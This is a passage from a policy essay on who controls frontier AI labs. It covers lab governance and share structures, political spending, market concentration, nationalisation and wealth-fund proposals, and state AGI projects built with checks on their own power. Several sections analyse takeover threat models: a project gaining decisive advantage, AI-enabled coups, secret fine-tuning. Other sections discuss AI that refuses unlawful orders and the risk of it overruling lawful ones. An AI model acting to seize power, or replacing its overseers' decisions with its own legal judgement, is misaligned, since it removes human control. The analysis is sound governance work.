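In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than 50 percent Chinese-owned, wherever they are based. Governments usually make decisions like this through sanctions. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. Anthropic had sensible security reasons both times, but with Mythos it was also deciding who could defend themselves first. Portfolio reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, doubts that companies can keep giving everyone "nation-state level" capabilities at the same time. If he is right, somebody will have to decide much more often who gets access first.

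The labs have also made it very cheap for the government to start using their products. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered theirs to federal agencies for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. Low introductory prices win customers who may later find it awkward to leave. In July 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with those three companies and Elon Musk's xAI. When President Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude in February 2026, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, so replacing a model was slow but evidently possible.

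The labs depend less on the government's money. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so the full $200 million would have been about 1 percent of one quarter's sales. Officials can hurt a lab in other ways, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, but threatening to buy from someone else gives them little leverage.

### Spending on elections

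In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its first named target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump.

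Other AI companies have also spent money on politics, though not all on the same side. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safety rules. Meta, which trains its own models, planned to spend $65 million on state races, the *New York Times* reported that month. Spending on federal lobbying was lower in 2025, at about $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic and about $26 million for Meta.

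These sums don't prove that the companies get the policies they want. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which much of the industry wanted and Amodei had publicly opposed. But campaign money can also influence legislators who are never targeted but fear they could be, and election results wouldn't show that. The companies could also spend far more. Anthropic's $20 million was less than three hours of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

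A federal agency can't lawfully spend its budget on getting candidates elected, so a state project couldn't lawfully gain power this way. The president who directed it would have other ways to gain power.

### Google's hold on DeepMind

Whether a lab's power is dangerous depends partly on who can overrule its chief executive. DeepMind's founders tried to settle this when they sold the company to Google in 2014, and got a promise of an ethics board and a ban on military use. They then spent years asking for legal autonomy, and considered a structure without shareholders, like the one some non-profits use. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that they thought a single company shouldn't control powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff in April 2021.

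DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with after the sale, because Google owned the lab and paid for its research. In its accounts for 2019, Google wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab in 2023, and in February 2025 it dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind's attempt to gain independence suggests that a lab has to secure it before selling itself, in a form the buyer can't later change.

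### OpenAI's board before and after 2023

At OpenAI, a non-profit board controlled the business and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's biggest investor. Altman returned within four days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that a later independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety.

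The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run a lab without researchers. The staff's revolt also checked the people in charge, and it helped a chief executive whose departure threatened a lucrative sale of the staff's shares. Researchers who can stop a board from dismissing someone could also stop a chief executive from doing something reckless, but they may not want to.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's safety committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

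This committee is a stronger check than anything OpenAI had in 2023, at least on paper. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, so he has no duty to the business. But many of the other directors sit on both boards, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it's "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Under OpenAI's procedures, Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee steps in. Outsiders can't easily judge how willing the committee is to do that.

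### What Anthropic's investors can vote on

The investors who bought Anthropic's newly listed shares can't control the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
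| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% of general shareholder votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote their single Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that if they can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of Class A shareholders. The Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the vote, and all the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9 percent. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 240 million Class A shares for each founder, so the seven together have more than 50.1 percent.

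The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders' vote decides the other three. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it could appoint directors who would. It has no authority over daily management. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that managers leave decisions about releasing a dangerous model to the board.

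It isn't clear how secure the trust is. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written before the listing, found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public. Mowshowitz reads the newer documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. That would give Anthropic's staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023.

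The founders also have a say in choosing the people who supervise them. They helped select the first trustees. The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so money may tempt them less than it would other owners, but the pledge doesn't limit their power.

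All these arrangements are mainly designed to stop investors from overriding a company's mission, which could be very useful if investors demanded the release of an unsafe model. But the founders, trustees and directors don't answer to the public, even though Anthropic says its purpose is to benefit humanity.

### Could a company become a world government?

*AGI and World Government*, a Forethought paper, considers the most extreme way a lab could gain power. If developers can make AI follow instructions reliably, the first project to build AGI must decide whose instructions the AGI follows, and by default that will be whoever governs the project. The AGI might then improve itself so quickly that the project gained a decisive strategic advantage over every country. The project could automate most of the economy, disarm other militaries and stop anyone from building a rival system, leaving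 everyone else with only as much power as it chose to give them.

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely developer to reach this position, because its home government has more force and can watch it. That government can also seize the company, or threaten to, once the danger becomes clear. A government with its own project has no such authority above it. Other countries would have to act from outside, perhaps by threatening war or cutting off its chip supplies.

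Forethought still thinks this scenario is a reason to prefer a project led by governments, ideally several democracies together. Corporate boards weren't designed to govern political power. A chief executive might outwit the board or stop obeying it, and if neither happened, the largest shareholders would be in charge of the world. Forethought also expects the home government to step in, so a private project could become a hastily arranged state one. It holds these views weakly and doesn't claim that they settle who should build AGI.

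An example with invented numbers shows why a less likely danger can still be the worse one. Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance of dominating the world, and a government project has a 6 percent chance. Suppose also that rule by the company would become a dictatorship 90 percent of the time, and rule by the government project 40 percent of the time:

Company: 2% × 90% = 1.8%

Government project: 6% × 40% = 2.4%

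The company is slightly safer here. If good rules cut the government's 40 percent to 25 percent, its total falls to 1.5 percent and the government becomes the safer one. Nobody knows the real numbers, so Forethought's claim about which developer is *least likely* to dominate isn't enough to show which one is safer.

The claim also assumes that the home government notices the danger in time and is willing and able to act. Britain was slow to control the East India Company, which won the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765. By 1803 the company had an army of about 200,000, which the historian William Dalrymple puts at twice the size of Britain's. Parliament was far stronger than the company at home, but India was months away by ship and many MPs owned the company's shares. Parliament began to supervise the company properly in 1773 and ended its rule only in 1858, after a huge rebellion.

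Secrecy could protect an AI lab as distance protected the East India Company. The US government sees unreleased models only if a lab agrees to show them, and a lab that used its best model privately for months could be well ahead before any official knew. Politicians might be reluctant to intervene because of election money, and the government might be unable to if its army ran on the lab's models. The government's advantage would also shrink if the lab kept copies of its model weights abroad. But a lab needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and American officials got Fable 5 restricted quickly once they were alarmed. Forethought's claim looks right for labs as they are now. It would become much less reliable if AI research that now takes years took only weeks, unless the government already had inspectors inside the labs.

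### Does competition keep the labs in check?

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman offered competition as a different safeguard, writing that it "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power." They also want common limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and proof that safeguards are adequate before a lab crosses each new capability threshold.

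Some market evidence supports them. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on access to language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025. A lab that mistreats its customers can lose them quickly. Amodei's opposition to the ban on state AI laws also shows that a lab may speak against a policy its rivals want.

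But there are only a few firms. Menlo gave Anthropic 40 percent of this market in 2025 and Google 21 percent, so with OpenAI they had 88 percent. American competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results. These three firms alone give:

40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770

US antitrust authorities call a market "highly concentrated" when it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Prices in this market might still be low, but a citizen who distrusts all three companies has few alternatives.

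The rivals also share owners and suppliers. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after the restructuring of 2025, and a month later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025), Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Court papers in 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, which competes with Google's own lab, DeepMind. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. A company with such large bills would find it hard to stop selling a profitable model, and a supplier that served every lab could put pressure on all of them.

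Another weakness is that the labs all depend on the same government. Competition between them can even help a president who makes an improper demand, because he needs only one lab to accept, as in the earlier example of five labs.

Competition can also put cautious labs at a disadvantage. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because it paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Altman and Brockman want common standards partly so that careful labs don't fall behind, which amounts to admitting that competition isn't enough by itself. But rules that the biggest labs help to write may keep smaller ones out. Trump's adviser David Sacks makes this complaint about Amodei's plan. According to Portfolio, he claims that a draft bill from Anthropic's lobbyists would apply to models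 trained with a hundredth of the computing power needed for today's best ones.

Competition is a reasonable check on one lab's power over its customers and over other labs. It does much less to limit what the labs can do together or to protect people who aren't their customers.

### What can a citizen do about it?

Someone whom a lab has harmed has different remedies from someone whom a government agency has harmed. In the United States, the main ones are:

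| What the citizen wants | Against a private lab | Against a federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| To see the records | Read what the company publishes, or sue and demand documents | File a freedom of information request, which the agency can refuse on security grounds |
| To challenge a refusal | Rely on the contract or on discrimination law | Often demand a hearing, and ask a court to overturn an arbitrary decision |
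| To resist punishment for criticism | Usually has no constitutional claim | Sue under the First Amendment |
| To get money for an injury | Sue for negligence or a defective product, often before a jury | Sue under a special statute, without a jury or punitive damages |
| To go elsewhere | Use another company's model | Usually impossible |
| To replace the people in charge | Buy shares, with little effect | Vote at the next election |

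A private lab is usually easier to sue for money than a nationalised one. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to authors whose work it had downloaded from pirate websites. The US government agreed to pay far less, in a case involving different harms and laws, after hackers stole the personal records of about 22 million people from the federal personnel office. It settled in 2022 for $63 million, which is less than $3 for each person affected, and only people who could show a financial loss qualified.

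An agency is easier to challenge than a lab over how it uses its power, because it has to give reasons for many of its decisions, while a lab can usually refuse a customer without explaining why. Anthropic's public mission doesn't make it as easy to challenge as an agency. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of a listed public benefit corporation, or $2 million of its shares if that is less, can sue to make its directors balance the interests they are supposed to consider. Someone who lost a job or a home because of Claude couldn't bring that claim.

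The freedom to use another model is also less useful than it looks. A person whose employer, bank or local council uses AI to judge them isn't the lab's customer and can't choose a different lab's model.

Legal remedies against government agencies are weakest in national security cases, and a national project would probably be secret. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to government surveillance because the people who sued couldn't prove that anyone was listening to them. A private lab that works for the military can also be harder to sue. Since 1988, contractors have had a defence against claims over defective military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Courts haven't settled how this defence applies to AI models, but if a lab could use it, someone injured by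 a military AI system might be unable to get compensation from either the company or the government.

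## Would public ownership give citizens a say?

The democratic case for nationalisation is that public ownership might give people influence over a lab even if they cannot sue it or take their business elsewhere. This argument would apply even if China had no AI industry, because it is about who profits from frontier AI and who decides what it is for.

Public ownership could pay citizens a dividend. It could also give them, or somebody acting for them, a vote on who runs the company. And it could let them decide what a model may do, such as whether the police may use it to read everyone's messages. Supporters of public ownership often promise all three together, but a plan can deliver one without the others.

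### The democratic case for nationalisation

In May 2026 the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. Khanna (2026) sets out their reasons in *Who should own AI?* before disagreeing with them. Baig and Annett fear that a handful of firms will turn economic power into political power. They also think the public has earned a share of the profits, because publicly funded research and everybody's data went into the models. This fairness argument supports paying citizens, but it doesn't show that citizens should run the labs. The public also paid for much of the early research behind the internet, and few people conclude that it should appoint Amazon's directors. The argument about power supports more than payment, because a dividend alone would leave the same people in charge.

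Khanna replies that these arguments apply to the few companies that build frontier models, but far less to chip factories and hardly at all to start-ups that build on other firms' models. Even for the frontier labs, he would rather the state regulate them than own them, because he expects state-owned labs to be slower and less capable.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), by Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, proposes waiting for the labs to fail and then splitting each company in two. Research and product development would become a national laboratory overseen by Congress. The data centres would work like public water or electricity companies, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. The new agencies would take no advertising, train only on properly licensed data, and aim for useful tools instead of AGI.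 Investors would not be bailed out, and researchers would get civil service pay.

Buying the labs after they fail would cost much less than the trillion-dollar purchases discussed earlier, but running them would still be expensive. Anthropic's lease commitments alone are about twice the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders give for the federal research budget, although a bankruptcy court could let a new owner drop many of them. Many researchers would probably leave if a private or foreign lab offered more, which Schneier and Sanders accept. Citizens might therefore gain a say over a useful public lab while the most powerful models came from elsewhere. The labs have also not failed so far, as Anthropic's sales and stock-market listing show.

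Ackerman wants the state to seize the labs now. He calls their ownership a "sovereignty question" that the people must win. As an example, he cites a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would have regulators block a model if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He sees this as a company proposing how many deaths the public should tolerate. Any law that lets officials block dangerous models needs some threshold, and Congress could choose a lower one, but he has a point that the industry shouldn't suggest the threshold.

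His method doesn't suit his aim very well. He wants to use the Defense Production Act, which gives its powers to the president and no longer authorises requisitioning property. A seizure under the Act would move control from the labs' executives to the White House. Citizens would gain a say only if Congress then wrote rules for what the White House could do.

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Futurism reported Sam Altman saying that "it might be better" if building AGI "were a government project". He added that he didn't know, and that it didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory". The journalist Casey Newton thinks Altman doesn't want the government to nationalise the labs, at least for now. In talks with the Trump administration, Altman has offered it shares.

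### Who would hold the shares, vote them and get the money?

Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested ways for the public to benefit from shares in AI companies without full nationalisation.

| Plan | Who would hold the shares | Who would vote them | Who would get the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders's bill: half of every large AI company | A federal fund | Seven commissioners | Everyone in America, directly and through public services |
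| OpenAI's reported offer: 5 percent of each leading lab | A government investment fund | Not settled | The public, by a method not yet settled |
| Trump's idea: stakes of no stated size | Undecided; officials have suggested a wealth fund or children's accounts | Undecided | "The American public", perhaps children first |
| Anthropic's fund: 5 percent of its own shares | A company that Anthropic owns | Probably nobody, because Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares | Charities or groups of people that the fund chooses |

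Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. Companies that reached that threshold later would pay then. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work within 90 days. According to a summary of the bill, the president would nominate the seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party.

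The tax would apply to all of a company's shares in proportion, so the fund should get half the votes as well as half the value. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin would drop from just over half the votes to just over a quarter. Half the votes can block a proposal but not pass one, though in practice the commissioners would win most contests because many small shareholders don't vote. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also called for the government to have equal representation on each company's board.

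TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives Sanders's bill virtually no chance of passing. Even if the new Democratic Congress passed it, Trump could veto it. The courts might also strike it down. Critics argue that, whatever Congress calls it, taking half a company's shares without payment is confiscation.

The *Financial Times* first reported OpenAI's offer on 2 July. In *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, Avcioglu (2026) values the stake at $42.6 billion. Altman suggested that Anthropic, Google, Meta and others hand over equal stakes, but it wasn't clear whether they would agree. The plan would probably need congressional approval, according to Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*.

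In June, Trump told reporters that public stakes in AI companies would almost be "a partnership with the American public", according to Reuters. His officials disagreed about the method. TAG24 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a wealth fund. Vice President JD Vance said Trump favoured "pre-distribution" over cash payments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*.

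By late November the US government had stakes in 41 companies, none of them a leading AI lab. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites an analyst who says Trump acquired the stakes without congressional approval. Trump was also considering a stake in Nvidia, although he worried that it might expose the government to charges of insider trading. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* quotes him as saying it was "probably not too late" to take one.

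Anthropic announced its own fund in October. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the fund could get another 2 percent of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rose by half above a set level, if the board agreed. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the company had not yet decided who would choose the recipients. The fund is corporate philanthropy and gives citizens no vote or right to payment.

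Wider shareholding spreads a company's gains much more than it spreads control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed it for AGI companies, and Elon Musk told Anthropic to give the shares directly to the public. Musk also promised every American child one share in SpaceX, which would cost about $10.7 billion, or $146 per child. Each child might get one vote, but it would change nothing among billions of others.

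### Could the fund pay everyone $1,000 a year?

Senator Sanders estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. For about 340 million people, the cost would be:

$1,000 × 340 million = $340 billion, or about 4.9 percent of $7 trillion

The bill sets the yearly payout at 5 percent, or $350 billion, which would cover the payments. But Sanders also wants the payout to help fund health care, education and housing, and the payments would leave only $10 billion for all three.

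The population figure is close enough, since the Census Bureau estimated about 342 million residents in mid-2025. The $7 trillion figure is possible if investors value the big technology companies mainly for AI, but nobody has put a market price on their AI businesses alone. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, estimate that 5 percent of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would be worth about $800 billion. All six would then be worth about $16 trillion, and half of that is $8 trillion. These values include Google's search advertising and Microsoft's office software, which Sanders would leave out, but his bill would also cover AI companies outside the six.

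The table shows what each fund could pay at 5 percent a year. It values OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $1 trillion.

| Fund | Value | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| The same fund after share prices halve | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 |
| Half of OpenAI and Anthropic only | $0.93 trillion | $46 billion | $136 |
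| 5 percent of six companies | $0.8 trillion | $40 billion | $118 |

Most of the $1,000 would therefore come from companies such as Nvidia and Google, and much less from the two labs people usually have in mind. Hill and Menke also consider selling the 5 percent stakes over ten years. If share prices rose by 10 percent a year, the sales would raise $1.4 trillion, or about $410 per person a year on average, but would empty the fund.

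Share prices could easily halve. The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel shares, and Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that their value rose to as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) asks what would protect the public if AI shares fell. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office says the companies would bear any losses. The Treasury couldn't lose money on the purchase because it would have paid nothing for the shares. But the fund would own half of each company, and its payments would fall along with share prices.

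Techdirt also asks how the public would actually get the money, which is the harder question. Shares produce cash only if the company pays dividends or the owner sells. To give the fund $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because the other shareholders would get the same amount. OpenAI and Anthropic both lose money. If the fund sold shares to make its payments, it would have to sell about 5 percent of its holdings a year, and after ten years its stake in each company would shrink from 50 percent to:

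50% × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 30%

The dividend would gradually use up the vote, so Congress would eventually have to choose between paying citizens and keeping half the votes.

Alaska has the longest American record with this kind of payment. It has invested part of its oil revenue in a fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) explains that payments vary partly because the state also uses the fund for its budget. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year.

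Alaska's fund also holds far more money per person. It has over $89 billion for about 740,000 people, or roughly $120,000 each, whereas Sanders's would have about $21,000 each. Paying every Alaskan $1,000 takes less than 1 percent of the fund. The state draws about 5 percent a year, the rate Sanders proposes, but less than a fifth of that went to dividends in 2025. If Congress divided the AI money the same way, each American would get about $200 at most. Alaska's fund also invests across many industries and countries, so a crash in one industry does it much less harm.

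### A regulator that owns what it regulates

A government that owned shares in a lab would gain when the lab's value rose, but it would also write the rules that could lower that value. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) worry that regulators would hesitate to enforce costly rules and that agencies would buy from the labs the government partly owned. They also doubt that a company can voluntarily offer shares to a government that controls its contracts, permits and mergers. Techdirt describes the 5 percent offer as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies.

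Citizens would share this conflict of interest. If a safety rule cut AI share prices by 10 percent, each person's yearly payment would fall by about $100 under Sanders's plan and by about $12 under a 5 percent plan with the same payout rate. A large dividend would give voters a reason to pay attention to AI, but also a reason to oppose rules that made AI less profitable.

The government already has a milder form of this conflict, because it takes 21 percent of company profits in tax. But the tax applies to every company, whereas a government that owned shares only in OpenAI would gain when OpenAI beat its rivals. Equal stakes in all the leading labs would remove most of the reason to favour one lab, but officials would still have a reason to protect the whole group from newcomers. Sanders's bill reduces this problem by taxing newcomers in the same way once they grow.

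R Street supports its warning about favouritism by citing the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to confuse the public's interest with that of existing companies. Kahn later ran the board that regulated American airlines, decided it was beyond repair, and helped abolish it. R Street also fears for free speech. It accuses Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, of threatening broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war.

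Neither the airline board nor Carr's commission needed to own companies to favour or threaten them, so R Street's evidence counts against heavy regulation at least as much as against public shareholding. Ownership would still add a less visible form of pressure. A company can challenge an official order in court, as Anthropic did, but the public may never hear what a government-appointed director asks for in a board meeting. Huddleston and DeHaven also ask whether the government could use its stake to get user data it couldn't otherwise obtain.

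An essay in Tech Policy Press proposes that a separate fund hold the shares, so that no ministry that regulates or buys AI could control them. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and any board seats would go to independent trustees with a narrow financial role. The companies would get no exemption from competition or liability law and no promise of a bailout. Even with these safeguards, the author worries that a small public stake could become a way for companies to buy "political indulgence".

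Non-voting shares address the fears about speech and data well, because the government would have no directors through whom to apply pressure. They do less to resolve the conflict over regulation, since the Treasury would still gain from a higher share price. They also remove the democratic part of the plan, because the public would be an investor without a vote.

Independent trustees could prevent politicians from controlling the votes. But trustees whose only duty was financial would vote for profit, like most other shareholders. Sanders gives his commissioners wider aims: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These aims will often conflict, so the commissioners would have to decide what the public wants. The president could also put pressure on them if the Supreme Court let him dismiss them.

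### What could citizens actually decide?

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, a dividend would give Americans no influence over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance, even if most of them wanted to stop it.

Under Sanders's bill, citizens would have some influence, but it would be very indirect. Voters elect the president and the Senate, who would choose the commissioners. The commissioners would vote for directors, who appoint a chief executive, who negotiates with the Pentagon. Shareholders don't usually vote on individual contracts. A president who wanted the surveillance could also nominate commissioners who agreed, and they might elect directors who would drop Anthropic's restriction.

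Voters would have more influence over a public agency of the kind Schneier and Sanders propose than over a private lab, because Congress would set the agency's budget and could write its rules. But the agency would be part of the executive branch, like the Pentagon, so it would find the Pentagon's requests harder to refuse than a private lab would. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog predicted that the current administration would use public labs for "authoritarian control". The proposal depends on Congress supervising the agency closely, even when the president's party controls Congress.

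A law against the surveillance would be the most direct route, and it needs no shares. It would bind the Pentagon whoever owned the model, and also cover the rival labs that accepted all lawful uses. Congress can likewise give people money by taxing AI profits, without worrying about selling its votes. Like Tech Policy Press' non-voting shares, though, the tax would pay citizens without letting them choose who runs a lab.

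Voting shares are most useful for decisions that are hard to write into law, such as who should be chief executive, how much to spend on safety research, or whether to delay a product over an unforeseen danger. At Anthropic and Alphabet, founders now have much of that power. Senate-confirmed commissioners would have a better claim to it, provided they published their votes and reasons so that citizens could judge them.

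## Could a state project be built with limits on its own power?

Several writers have designed national or international AGI projects that would be harder to abuse. Forethought asks what would stop any of these projects from ignoring its rules once it had become extremely powerful.

Some limits, such as an act of Congress forbidding the project to lobby politicians, would work only while officials obeyed them or somebody enforced them. Other limits depend on something that people outside the project hold and the project can't easily take back, such as a copy of the model, a factory that makes its chips, or a key that shuts down its data centres. Court orders fall somewhere in between, because judges have no troops, but an official who defies them may lose the cooperation of people who still respect the courts.

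### A project that trains models but doesn't sell them

One of Forethought's suggestions is to limit the project to pre-training and safety testing. Pre-training, the first stage of training, produces a base model, which can continue a piece of writing but isn't very good at following instructions. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies. These companies would fine-tune the models, which means training them further to become useful assistants or programmers, and compete to sell the results. Congress could also forbid the project from earning money, buying advertising or investing in media companies.

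Under this design, the companies keep engineers, customers and know-how that the project lacks. A president who wanted AI for an illegal surveillance programme would have to ask a company for it or have the project fine-tune a base model in secret. Secret fine-tuning might not be very hard, since hobbyists have fine-tuned small open models on a single rented chip and the project would own the biggest computers in the country.

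The division of labour matters more if the later stages of training take a lot of computing power, and labs have put much more into them since 2024. But the companies would then need huge data centres of their own. If the government allowed this, AGI development would no longer be concentrated in one project. Otherwise, the companies would depend on the project's computers.

### How old may the shared models be?

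Forethought's weight-sharing rule would keep a leading developer's rivals within a factor of ten in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Congress might prefer a simpler rule, such as sharing every model after six months, but if research sped up, the same delay would leave rivals much further behind.

Suppose the effective computing power behind the best model grows tenfold every year. The best model then has this many times the effective computing power of one that is six months old:

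10^(6/12) ≈ 3.2

If AI speeds up research so that the same growth takes two months, the gap becomes:

10^(6/2) = 1,000

The project could get very far ahead of everyone else without breaking a six-month rule. A rule based on computing power would keep the gap at tenfold, but outsiders would need the project's training records to check its calculations.

Once the project has given a company a set of model weights, it can't take them back. Each handover therefore creates a check on the project that doesn't depend on its good behaviour, but the project could still break its promise to hand over the next set. Sharing also gives thieves more places to steal the weights from.

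### Giving Congress and the courts their own copies

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that companies are badly placed to police how officials use their models, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Legislatures often lack access and expertise. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends sharing AI capabilities with several independent groups and building technical skill inside the legislature.

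If Congress used the model through an account on the project's computers, the executive could read Congress's questions or cut off its access. A copy on Congress's own chips, run by its own staff, would be much harder to take away. Courts could use their own copy to examine automated decisions that people had challenged.

The opposition would need a legal right to see the project's records and use its best model, because a president's allies may control both chambers of Congress and not want to investigate him. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can force an inquiry. Congress could similarly let a quarter of either chamber demand access to the project. But Congress's record is discouraging, because in 1995 it abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given it independent technical advice for about $20 million a year.

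### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order, developers could train the AI to refuse it instead. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The proposal builds on the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. That law assumes that employees must still obey the law themselves, so employers can't evade it by delegating illegal work.

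*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) places such ideas in a new field called legal alignment, and warns against assuming that the legal system will adapt to superintelligence without help. But someone still has to decide what the law means. A model that followed the government's lawyers would have helped with the bulk collection of telephone records that a court later found unlawful. Letting the model interpret the law itself could lead it to refuse orders that judges would later uphold.

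A narrower rule seems more workable, in which the model could refuse a short list of plainly illegal orders, such as falsifying a vote count, and hold doubtful ones until a judge had ruled. This would restore some of the delay that human officials now cause, but only if the people giving the orders couldn't retrain the model. The project would have to publish the model's instructions, let outsiders test every new version, and stop agencies from switching versions without approval from a second institution.

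Forethought also recommends two limits to prevent coups that depend less on a single model's behaviour. It says armed forces should buy AI systems from several suppliers, and no one person should direct enough of those systems to stage a coup. A national project would make it harder to have several suppliers, unless companies could still build military systems from the project's base models.

### Outside audits and a board with a veto

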